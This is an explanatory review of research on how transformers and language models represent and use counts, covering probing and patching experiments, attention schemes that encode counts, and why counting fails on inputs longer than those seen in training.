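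Grant and colleagues also tested whether the network instead recomputes the total at every step. In a one-layer network without positional encodings, they manually added one extra token's contribution to the attention average. This changed when the network produced the end token, with 100% accuracy. The network therefore uses these contributions, but it needs only the sign of their sum to decide when to stop, so it can solve the task without an absolute count.

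In the two-layer networks, changing the +1 or −1 value of a single token had the predicted effect in 80% of trials. With filler tokens in the training data, this rose to 93.5%. Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks trained without filler partly relied on position instead of adding up tokens.

### Small transformers that write out their matches

Shan and colleagues compared two small transformers, each with four layers of eight heads. The input contains three characters followed by 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The network must output how many of the 256 are among the three, always a number from 1 to 10. One network answers directly. The other first writes out every match in order, without numbering them, and then gives the total. After the same number of training steps, the direct network was right on 21% of inputs and the other on 95%. Each network was trained only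 once, so the results do not show how much accuracy depends on the random seed.

To follow the heads during training, Shan and colleagues measured attention at 101 checkpoints. Suppose the answer position gives the $j$-th of $k$ matches an attention weight of $a_j$, and these weights add up to $A$. The broad retrieval score is

$$B = \frac{A}{k}\,\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{a_j}{A}\log\frac{a_j}{A}\Big).$$

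A head that divides 60% of its attention evenly among four matches has a broad retrieval score of 0.6. If the same 60% goes to only one of them, the score is 0.15. The targeted retrieval score measures how much attention goes to the next match just before the network outputs it. Heads with a high broad score developed in the first layer of the direct network, while heads with a high targeted score developed in the last layer of the other network.

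At 11 of these checkpoints, Shan and colleagues also tested whether a nearest-centroid classifier could read the counts. At the end of training, it recovered the total from the last layer at the direct network's answer position in 24% of cases, about as often as the network itself was right. The direct network therefore does not seem to contain a clear count that it fails to output.

In the network that writes out matches, the classifier recovered the total in 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence of counting than it seems, because each match adds exactly two tokens to the output, so the distance between the end of the input and the answer determines the total. After 400 training steps, the classifier already recovered the total perfectly when the network received a correct list of matches. Without that list, the network produced a correct list only 2% of the time and a correct total 12%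 of the time.

By contrast, the classifier's accuracy on the running count, meaning the number of matches written so far, fell from 74% after 200 steps to 31% at the end of training. Shan and colleagues suggest that the early score may reflect the regular structure of the list. Decoding accuracy is not a measure of how well a network counts, since it fell here while the network became much better at the task.

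When Shan and colleagues set the activations at the written matches to zero, accuracy fell from 95% to 59%. Zeroing the activations at the matches in the original input left it at 95%. This shows that the network computes its final answer from the list it has written. Accuracy may have stayed as high as 59% because of length again, since the intervention left all positions unchanged.

They also copied the activations of one written match over those of a neighbouring one, to see whether the network would continue from the copied match. The next character agreed with that continuation in 45% of cases, compared with 7% when they copied the original activations back. Random changes of the same size produced agreement in 29% of cases, so much of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

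### Running counts in language models

Shan and colleagues tested whether the same findings hold in language models, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Both models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. They had to count short records, each giving a score for a city, scattered through about 10,000 tokens of essays.

For direct answers, probes were fitted to the last token of each record, where the running count is the number of records so far. Ridge regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma, but nearest-centroid classification identified the exact count in only 46% of cases for Qwen and 40% for Gemma.

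These scores are more consistent than they look. In the test set, a running count of 1 is ten times as common as a running count of 10, and the counts have a variance of 6. An $R^2$ of 0.910 therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{0.09\times 6}\approx 0.73$, and an $R^2$ of 0.827 to about 1.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the predictions gives the right count about 50% and 38% of the time, respectively. The activations put the counts in the right order, but the activations for neighbouring counts overlap.

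Position could also account for much of the $R^2$. Each passage has ten fixed slots for records, and a passage with fewer records uses only the earliest slots. If the slots are placed at random, a record's position alone predicts its running count with an $R^2$ of about 0.77, which is not far below Gemma's score.

Shan and colleagues then tested whether the direction found by the ridge probe controls the answer. This followed Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), who reported in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that they could steer counts. The new test shifted the activations at the last record by one standard deviation along the probe's direction. Gemma's answers did not change. When the shift should have raised Qwen's answer, the few changes were mostly from 3 to 2, and shifts along random directions also lowered the answer.

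This failure is limited evidence against a counting direction. The test used ten prompts per model, all with three records, because neither model had answered any of the held-out ten-record prompts correctly. It also changed only the last record, but the relevant attention heads collect information from all three.

Another result is stronger evidence that the models do not rely on the running count at the end of each record. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text and then restored the original activations. Restoring whole records in the first layer reduced the error in the expected answer by about half the true count. Restoring only the last token of each record had almost no effect, although the probes had found the running count there. The models evidently use information from the records, but this copy of the count is not enough to restore the answer.

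### What patching the answer state shows

The models produce their answer at the end of the prompt. Copying the final layer's activation vector from that position into another run changed the output to the source run's count in 95.8% of cases for Qwen and 100% for Gemma. These results are weak evidence of how the models count, because the models compute their output directly from that vector, so copying it also copies the answer.

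Patching the final layer of the small direct network reproduced the source run's answer in 100% of cases, but that answer matched the true count in only 17%. Patching one layer earlier made the output follow the source run in 75% of cases, which is more informative because the network still had a layer of processing left.

A more selective test on the language models removed only three directions linked to the count from the answer vector, several layers before the output. This increased the error by about half the true count, compared with removing an equally large part of the vector in other directions. This test is better evidence that the models use a count because it leaves most of the vector intact.

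The spacing of the answer vectors also suggests something about their form. Shan and colleagues measured the distance between the average vectors for neighbouring counts. The distance for the pairs 8–9 and 9–10 is 0.057 times that for the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 in Qwen, and 0.106 times in Gemma. A straight counting direction would give a ratio of 1, while a reciprocal encoding, $1/(k+1)$, would give 0.077, which is between the two measured values. However, the vectors would also crowd together if a model tended to give the same wrong answer for nine and ten records, and both models do badly at such counts.

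### Counting with written-out reasoning

When the models wrote out their reasoning, the running count became much easier to read in some cases. Shan and colleagues report a nearest-centroid accuracy of 98% for Qwen on 30 inputs, compared with 46% when it answered the same inputs directly. They selected inputs for which Qwen listed all ten records correctly and numbered them, so at the end of each item the model can attend to the number it has just written. Across all the inputs, which varied in count and format, the accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma.

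The most important intervention therefore used lists without numbers. Shan and colleagues replaced the activations of one item with those of the next. If the models track their progress in these activations, replacing the fourth item's activations with the fifth's, for example, should make them skip the fifth item and produce the sixth. Qwen skipped ahead as predicted in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. In nearly all of these trials, the item after that was also correct without further intervention.

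The models clearly use the copied activations, but these include the city's name as well as any running count. A model that searches for the record after "Seoul" would behave the same way without counting. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers the name and the count together. A researcher could separate them by copying an item from a different passage in which the same city appears at another position. The next record would then show whether the model follows the name or the count.

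The table compares these models with the small network. Arrows show accuracy before and after a change, and values in brackets are for controls that kept the original activations.

| Result | Evidence of | Small networks | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total decoded, direct answer | presence | 24% | 67% | 58% |
| Total decoded, matches written out | presence | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| Running count decoded from written items | presence | 31% | 59% | 72% |
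| Answer correct after blanking matches in the input | use | 95% → 95% | 97% → 97% | 70% → 70% |
| Answer correct after blanking the written reasoning | use | 95% → 59% | 97% → 1% | 70% → 15% |
| Next item follows the copied one | use | 45% (7%) | 80% (0%) | 70% (7%) |

The main result already appears in the small network, where the final answer comes from the written list and no longer from the original input. The small network is a less useful guide to decoding in the language models. Its running count is hard to decode, even though its answers are nearly always right. The language models' running count is easier to decode, and they respond much more clearly to copied items.

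### Decodable counts and wrong answers

Venkatesh asked five language models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Yet linear probes recovered the number of repetitions almost perfectly from all five models. Venkatesh concludes that the failing models represent the correct count, but that a late feed-forward layer overwrites it.

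To find that layer, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 before the feed-forward step of layer 14 and 8 after it. The number before the step was 12 for every list length shown from 8 to 15. It should rise with the length of the list if the step were overwriting a correct count, so the logit lens did not find the correct count there either.

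Removing the suspected layer is a more direct test. The table gives the answers when Venkatesh replaced the layer's output with zeros or with its average for lists of ten different words:

| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
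| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, one answer is correct before the change and none are correct after it. Layer 14 affects the answer, but removing it does not reveal a correct count. Results from the 3B model support the explanation better. Every answer is within one of the correct count when the average replaces the layer's output, so some quantity that grows with the list must reach the model's output by another route.

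That quantity could still be the length of the list, because the length always equalled the number of repetitions in the probes' training data. Venkatesh also replaced one of the ten apples with a banana, which made the length 10 and the number of apples 9. All five models gave a wrong answer when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B, which had been right about ten apples, still answered 10, as a model that measures length would. It usually stopped answering 10 when there were two or more bananas, so it does not ignore the words altogether. Applying the existing probes to the lists with one banana would show whether they predict 9 or 10.

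The format of the list also affects the results. With commas between the words, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly about ten apples, but Llama-3.2-1B did not. The commas also reversed the effect of layer 26 in Llama-3.2-3B, so that it favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. This fits the claim that the layer responds to a particular input format, but it doesn't establish what the probes read.

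### A curved count of characters

The clearest evidence that a language model uses an internal count comes from predicting line breaks, a task that never requires the model to state the count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last newline, but its input consists of tokens of different lengths, so it has to add up those lengths. Unlike the histogram task, this does not require comparing tokens to see which are the same.

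A linear probe predicted the character count after the second layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

They found the same structure by breaking activations down into sparsely active features. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range. In one example, the two active features covered about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Most counts activate two neighbouring features, whose relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The encoding therefore lies between a single direction and one-hot count features. Curves and overlapping features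 were the two remaining explanations for Ait Hou and colleagues' probe results on lists. Here, both describe the same activations.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve is useful. A single direction would have to fit 150 counts, so either the highest counts would need very large magnitudes or neighbouring counts would lie too close together. Layer normalization makes this worse because it limits how far apart points can be. One-hot features would avoid the problem but take up 150 dimensions.

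The other reason is that the model has to compare the character count with the line width. If each were a single number, their product would increase with either one instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. When both are represented on a curve, an attention head can rotate the character counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is about to end. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate of the remaining space.

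To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters so far and altered the model's representation of that count. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, only within the six-dimensional subspace. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace altogether made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next but had little effect elsewhere. Because both tests change only the proposed encoding, they support a specific claim about how the model represents the count.

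Intervening on the text gave a similar result. Some of the heads that measure line length normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in code diffs they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

### Linear and reciprocal attention to the newline

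To explain how attention could produce such a count, Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head. It gives each token since the last newline a fixed attention weight $\alpha$, and the newline receives the rest. After $j$ tokens, the newline's weight is

$$a_{\text{newline}} = 1-\alpha j .$$

The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector whose magnitude is proportional to its number of characters. The output is therefore $\alpha$ times the total number of characters. Softmax still computes an average, but the average behaves like a sum because the newline receives the remaining attention. The scheme works for up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, at which point the newline's attention weight reaches zero.

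In the reciprocal scheme, the reference token and all the tokens to be counted have equal scores, and the reference token's weight is $1/(j+1)$. The two schemes are closely related. If the newline's score is higher than the others by $b$, softmax gives it a weight of

$$\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+j}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha j}, \qquad \alpha=e^{-b}.$$

Setting $b=0$ produces the reciprocal. With a large $b$ and few tokens, the weight is close to $1-\alpha j$. The table compares the three for $\alpha=0.05$:

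| Tokens since the newline | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $1-0.05j$ | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Softmax with a fixed score gap, $1/(1+0.05j)$ | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocal, $1/(1+j)$ | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Each additional token lowers the linear weight by the same amount, so it doesn't crowd large counts together as the reciprocal does. But for the weight to follow a straight line exactly, the gap between the newline's score and the other tokens' scores would have to shrink as the line of text grows. A positional encoding could shrink this gap by making the newline's score depend on its distance.

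The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku follow the simplified scheme only loosely. One attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then gradually shifts to the most recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the line's length, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads make the same shift at different distances. The output of each head in the first layer is nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. The combined output of five of these heads predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

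## Counting beyond the training length

The simplified newline head works only up to a fixed number of tokens, and most other encodings also have a limited range. Length generalization, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training, can fail for three reasons. The quantity that encodes the count may depend on the input length. The output layer may have no usable answer for counts that never occurred in training. Finally, the longer input may need position embeddings that training never adjusted.

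### How each encoding changes with length

An output layer trained on inputs of $n_0$ tokens learns which count each value of the encoding represents at that length. At another length $n$, the same value can represent a different count.

With a BOS token and a score gap of $b$, the reciprocal of the BOS weight rises with the count, but it also rises by $e^{-b}$ for each additional non-matching token. The output layer therefore infers the count

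$$k' = k + \frac{n-n_0}{e^{b}-1}.$$

At $b=1$, each additional token adds 0.58 to the inferred count. The BOS token's weight is 0.111 when a token occurs once in a sequence of 20 and 0.110 when it occurs seven times in a sequence of ten, so a network fitted to sequences of ten tokens would output seven in both cases.

The table shows the inferred count, before rounding, for a token that occurs four times. The output layer fits inputs of ten tokens.

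| Encoding | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS weight, gap of 1 | 4 | 9.8 | 56.4 |
| BOS weight, gap of 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| BOS weight, gap of 5 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| BOS weight, gap of $2\log n$ | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Frequency vector | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Shared vector without softmax, 32 token types | 4 | 344 | 3,064 |
| BOS token without softmax | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A large fixed gap delays the error. At $b=10$, the inferred count shifts by one half after about 11,000 additional tokens. But a network trained on a single length can perform well with a small gap. Training on mixed lengths, as Weiss and colleagues did, penalizes small gaps.

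To remove the error at every length, the gap has to grow with $\log n$. A gap of exactly $\log n$ isn't quite enough, because the non-matching tokens together receive $1-k/n$ times as much attention as one match, which still changes with length. An output layer fitted to ten tokens would read a count of 7 among 1,000 tokens as 7.8. With a gap of $2\log n$, the leak is smaller than $1/n$ and soon becomes negligible. Ordinary softmax attention doesn't scale its scores with length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies a theoretical model that multiplies all attention scores by $\log n$, so that any gap above one before the multiplication makes the leak vanish on long inputs.

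The frequency vector has an error in the opposite direction, because a token's share shrinks as the input grows. Dividing by the BOS token's share corrects this, as in the bracket programs that Huang and colleagues extracted.

Numerical precision sets another limit. The reciprocals for counts of $k$ and $k+1$ differ by $1/((k+1)(k+2))$. In bfloat16, this difference drops below the spacing of representable numbers at a count of 180, and the first neighbouring counts to round to the same number are 189 and 190. Storing the count directly is only slightly better, since it fails above 256. The reciprocal fails much earlier if the same component also contains a constant of one. Bfloat16 numbers between one and two are 1/128 apart, so counts of 13 and 14 already round to the same number.

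### Counts that the output layer never learned

Even a perfect encoding of a count doesn't help if the output layer cannot produce that count as an answer. In a network that chooses among count classes, each training example raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of the others. If no training input has a count above 50, every example lowers the score for 51, so the network learns not to give that answer.

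A network that outputs the count as a single number must fail above some maximum count if it uses softmax attention with bounded embeddings and position codes. Softmax attention returns weighted averages, so its output stays within a bounded region however long the input is, and feed-forward layers with fixed weights map that region to a bounded range of numbers. The limit does not apply to attention without softmax, which Ouellette and colleagues used in the model that generalized to larger grids.

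### A test in which everything changes

Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers on query count with 32 token types and 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as the inputs exceeded 50 tokens. They conclude that the networks had not learned a general method of counting.

The test can't show why the networks failed, because all three possible causes were present. The networks used learned absolute position embeddings, and training had never adjusted the embeddings for positions 51 to 400. The average count also rose from 2.5 to 13.5. At the training length, the chance of a count of 13 or more is below one in 30 million, so the 1.5 million training inputs probably contained none. The networks had also trained on only one length, so they could have relied on each token's share of the input instead of its count.

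The size of the error could help to separate these explanations. If a network kept converting shares into counts as it did at 50 tokens, it would underestimate every count by a factor of $n/50$. Its average error, divided by the average count, would be

$$1-\frac{50}{n},$$

which is 0.5 at 100 tokens and 0.875 at 400. This value can never exceed one. A larger error would mean that something else had gone wrong, such as untrained position embeddings disturbing the attention scores.

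Yehudai and colleagues isolated one cause of failure on unfamiliar tokens. Networks with learned embeddings failed on token types missing from training. Networks that represented each type by a point on a number line or by a fixed random vector did better, and their absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. Counts shrink in larger vocabularies, so this error grew relative to the counts. Still, the comparison shows that untrained embeddings were part of the problem. An equivalent test for length would replace the learned position embeddings and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

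They also gave arrays of 5 to 30 numbers to four small language models from 2024. The errors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B grew steeply with array length, while those of Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini grew more slowly. Yehudai and colleagues describe this as a failure to extrapolate to unseen lengths, but these models had trained on far longer texts, so the result only shows that higher counts are harder for them.

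### Tests that change one thing at a time

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, designed tasks to separate the causes. Their networks follow GPT-2's design, with 1,024 dimensions and one, two or four layers. In the basic task, the input is one symbol repeated, and the network outputs at each position how many copies have appeared so far.

One way to avoid untrained positions is to start numbering each training input at a random position. An input of 50 tokens might occupy positions 31 to 80, for example, and over many inputs every position embedding gets trained.

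The networks also had to learn the names of numbers higher than any count in training. Networks trained on the list 1, 2, 3 and so on learned to recite it perfectly but had 0% accuracy on longer inputs, whatever position code they used. Learning that 51 follows 50 evidently does not teach a network to recognize 51 items.

Three other designs provide more help:

- In the helper-token task, the networks see one symbol with high counts and another only with low counts. The test asks for high counts of the other symbol.
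- In the shifted-start task, the input begins with a number, and the count continues from there. After a 60, thirty copies of the symbol lead to the answer 90. The network thus learns to output 90 without ever seeing 90 copies.
- In selective counting, the input mixes ten symbols, and each position reports how often its own symbol has appeared so far. Test inputs are longer than those in training, but no count exceeds ten, the highest count in training.

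In another task, modular counting, the model outputs only the last digit of the running count, so the possible answers stay the same for longer inputs. Chang and Bisk point out that a stack of such counters could produce every digit of a number of any size.

The table gives the accuracy of four-layer networks on the part of the test inputs beyond the training length. The scalar code stores the position in a single dimension.

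| Task | New in the test | No code | Sinusoidal | Learned absolute | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number list | high counts of any symbol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helper token | high counts of this symbol | 100% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Shifted start | high counts of any symbol | 46.1% | 48.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.8% |
| Selective | length, but not the counts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 98.2% |
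| Modular | high counts, but no new answers | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

These figures are optimistic because Chang and Bisk report the best of five random seeds for each setting, measured at whichever point in training gave the best test result. On shifted starts, the scalar code's median is 30.7%, compared with its best result of 83.8%, while the rotary code's median is still 96.6%.

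The number-list and helper-token results show how much counting beyond the training length depends on the output layer. Some networks with the helper token apply what they have learned about high numbers to another symbol, which would be impossible if each symbol needed its own output rule. But every token in these inputs is the same, so the count equals the distance from the start, and the networks may be measuring length regardless of the symbol.

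Shifted starts are the best test of how the networks encode high counts, because training covers every answer and every position number. Only the rotary code came close to perfect accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens after training on 50. It failed when the test inputs were four times as long as the training inputs. Chang and Bisk attribute such failures to counts outside the training range. But an input with 90 copies also contains tokens farther apart than any in training, so the task does not separate the effect of a new count from that of a new distance.

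Selective counting isolates the effect of length, because all the counts and answers are familiar and only the length is new. Networks without a position code were nearly perfect, so training can find an encoding that doesn't depend on length. Networks with the rotary code failed, although they reached 99.7% within the training range. Chang and Bisk found that the attention score between two symbols varied most with their positions under the rotary code. Attention to matching tokens then depends on how far away they are, which distorts the count in longer inputs. The position code causes this failure, because the same network succeeds without one.

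Depth also affected generalization. With one layer and no position code, accuracy on selective counting was 96.0% within the training range and 9.3% beyond it. A network that relies on shares could produce this pattern. The shares of ten symbols usually determine their counts, since they are ambiguous only when all the counts have a common factor, but the rule for converting shares to counts changes with the length. Chang and Bisk propose that deeper networks use the first layer to recognize the first token, which can then serve as a BOS token. Later layers would compute $1/n$ and $k/n$ and derive the count from them. With an actual BOS token, single-layer networks with sinusoidal or learned position codes generalized, but those with the rotary code did not benefit.

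Results on the modular task confirm the proof that averaging alone cannot count identical tokens. Networks without a position code failed even within the training range, as did networks with a rotary code, which changes the attention scores but not the vectors that attention averages. Adding a BOS token raised accuracy to 100% within the training range, but beyond that range accuracy was only 8.6% without a position code and 41.6% with the rotary code.

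A single-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy on all of these counting tasks. For a recurrent network, adding one to a running count is the same operation at step 5 as at step 500. Newer recurrent designs that allow parallel training did worse. Mamba, one of these designs, reached 97.5% accuracy on shifted starts with four layers, but 16.6% on modular counting. Chang and Bisk suspect that the restrictions that make parallel training possible also limit how these networks can update a count.

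### Comparing counts instead of reporting them

Many tasks need counts only for a comparison, and this avoids several of the problems. C-RASP is a dialect of RASP for such tasks. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, list its operations. A program can check which token a position holds, count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and test whether one count is at most another. This program checks whether B has occurred more often than D:

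$$\begin{aligned}
C_B(i) &= \#[\,j\le i\,]\;(t_j = B)\\
C_D(i) &= \#[\,j\le i\,]\;(t_j = D)\\
P(i) &= \big(C_D(i)+1 \le C_B(i)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

For the input [A,B,D,D,B,B] it gives:

| Token | A | B | D | D | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $C_D$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $P$ | false | true | false | false | false | true |

A transformer can run this program with uniform attention and a BOS token. The BOS token's share of the attention serves as the unit, as in the bracket programs. The transformer doesn't need to compute a reciprocal or have a separate output class for each count.

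C-RASP can also express a limited version of the histogram task. The program uses inventory-based counting: it counts every token type separately, picks the count for the current token with a conditional operation, and tests whether it equals 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program works on inputs of any length, but only up to a maximum count, because it has a fixed number of lines and so can contain only a fixed number of these tests.

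C-RASP has no direct equivalent of relation-based counting, because in C-RASP the current token cannot determine which other tokens receive attention. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) prove in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that this restriction can require much larger programs. To look up one of $2^r$ stored items, every C-RASP program needs a size of at least order $2^r/r$, whereas a single softmax head needs a width of order $r$.

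*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects C-RASP with training by analysing an idealized procedure that selects the simplest transformer that answers correctly on all inputs up to some length. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the selected transformer is correct at every length once the training inputs are long enough. This guarantee covers transformers without position codes, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains. For transformers with absolute position codes, the same guarantee holds if the task can be solved in an extended version of C-RASP with operations on positions.

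Training does not search for the simplest network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization known to its authors, but notes that problems remain. The selective-counting results fit the theory. With ten symbols and counts of at most ten, a C-RASP program exists, and networks without a position code did generalize. Shifted starts and the number list require counts without a fixed maximum, so the theory gives no reason to expect success on them.

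### How long the training inputs have to be

The theorem does not specify how long "long enough" is. Izzo and colleagues answer this for small transformers in the idealized setting. They look for a length $N$ such that any two networks that nearly agree on all inputs up to length $N$ also nearly agree on all longer ones. If one network is the correct solution and the other is the trained network, then success up to length $N$ guarantees success on longer inputs too.

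For one-layer networks with $q$ bits of precision, and with the influence of position held fixed, their bound has the form

$$N = O\!\left(\max\left\{2^{q/g},\; \frac{K^2 m^6}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}\right),$$

where $g$ is the smallest nonzero gap between attention scores, $K$ measures the size of the weights, $m$ is the number of token types and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

The term $2^{q/g}$ comes from attention leaking to non-matching tokens. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ means that a gap of $g$ reduces the relative attention to a non-matching token to $n^{-g}$. Once this is below $2^{-q}$, it rounds to zero, and attention becomes an exact average over the highest-scoring tokens. With eight bits ($q = 8$), this happens at 256 tokens for a gap of 1 and at 65,536 tokens for a gap of 0.5.

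From then on, the output depends on the proportions of the tokens that receive attention. The proof takes a long input and constructs a short one with nearly the same proportions. Each network gives nearly the same output on both inputs, so if the two networks agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one.

This argument works for comparisons and ratios but not for reporting a count, since inputs with the same proportions can have different counts. Longer inputs produce new shares that lie between those from training, so the network has to interpolate, but a new high count produces a BOS weight below any from training, so the network has to extrapolate.

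Izzo and colleagues tested the prediction on a task with three token types. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counts of two of them, the target is

$$\sin\!\left(\omega\,\frac{c_0-c_1}{c_0+c_1}\right).$$

The error of one-layer transformers rose as inputs grew past the training length, then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer, and at a higher value when $\omega$ was larger. A large $\omega$ makes the target change quickly with the ratio, so the network needs to see more finely spaced ratios during training.

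These experiments support the direction of each effect but not the exact exponents in the formula. For two-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues derive a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. They leave open whether the dependence on the score gap matters in practice.

### Tests at eight times the training length

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP and six other theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. To test length generalization, they trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They combined three network sizes with nine positional encodings and trained each of the 27 configurations with five random seeds. A task counted as solved if one trained network reached 90% accuracy at every size, with accuracy rescaled so that the best constant guess scored zero.

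Transformers solved the majority task, which asks whether at least half of the input bits are ones. With 256 random bits, about 5% of inputs contain exactly 128 ones. A network that required 129 ones but was otherwise perfect would score 89.5%, just below the 90% needed to pass. The successful network must therefore compare the counts of ones and zeros with hardly any systematic error.

Predicting which brackets may come next was harder. With no limit on depth, the only success was one seed of a medium-sized network with a BOS token and no position code. A short C-RASP program solves this task, and the BOS token provides the unit it needs. But at the end of the longest inputs, one level of depth changes the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets by only 0.002, compared with 0.015 for the longest training inputs. An answer also counted as correct only if the network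 was right at every position.

With a depth limit of four, no configuration succeeded, although a C-RASP program exists for this version too. Huang and colleagues' networks had been right on all test inputs for depth limits of two and three, but those inputs were at most three times as long as the training inputs. Untrained position embeddings can't explain every failure, because Altabaa and colleagues tried many position codes and also tried using none. Missing count classes can't explain the failures either, because none of these tasks has a number as its answer. The remaining possible explanations are that the comparison wasn't precise enough or that the networks learned a different method in training.

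Even at the training length, networks can fail to learn parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd. In a separate experiment with a single network design, Altabaa and colleagues trained on 65,536 eight-bit examples, and accuracy on those same examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. The theory predicts a different failure, on inputs longer than those in training, because C-RASP cannot express parity.

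C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 length-generalization results, more than any of the other theories. Two of its three errors were on the bracket tasks with a depth limit. The third was on a retrieval task that C-RASP classifies as hard because the attention has to depend on the current token, but some transformers solved it at every length.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models. Without written-out reasoning, none of them solved majority at 128 bits. GPT-5 solved both majority and parity at that length when it could reason first, which let it work through the bits in steps instead of computing the answer in a single pass.
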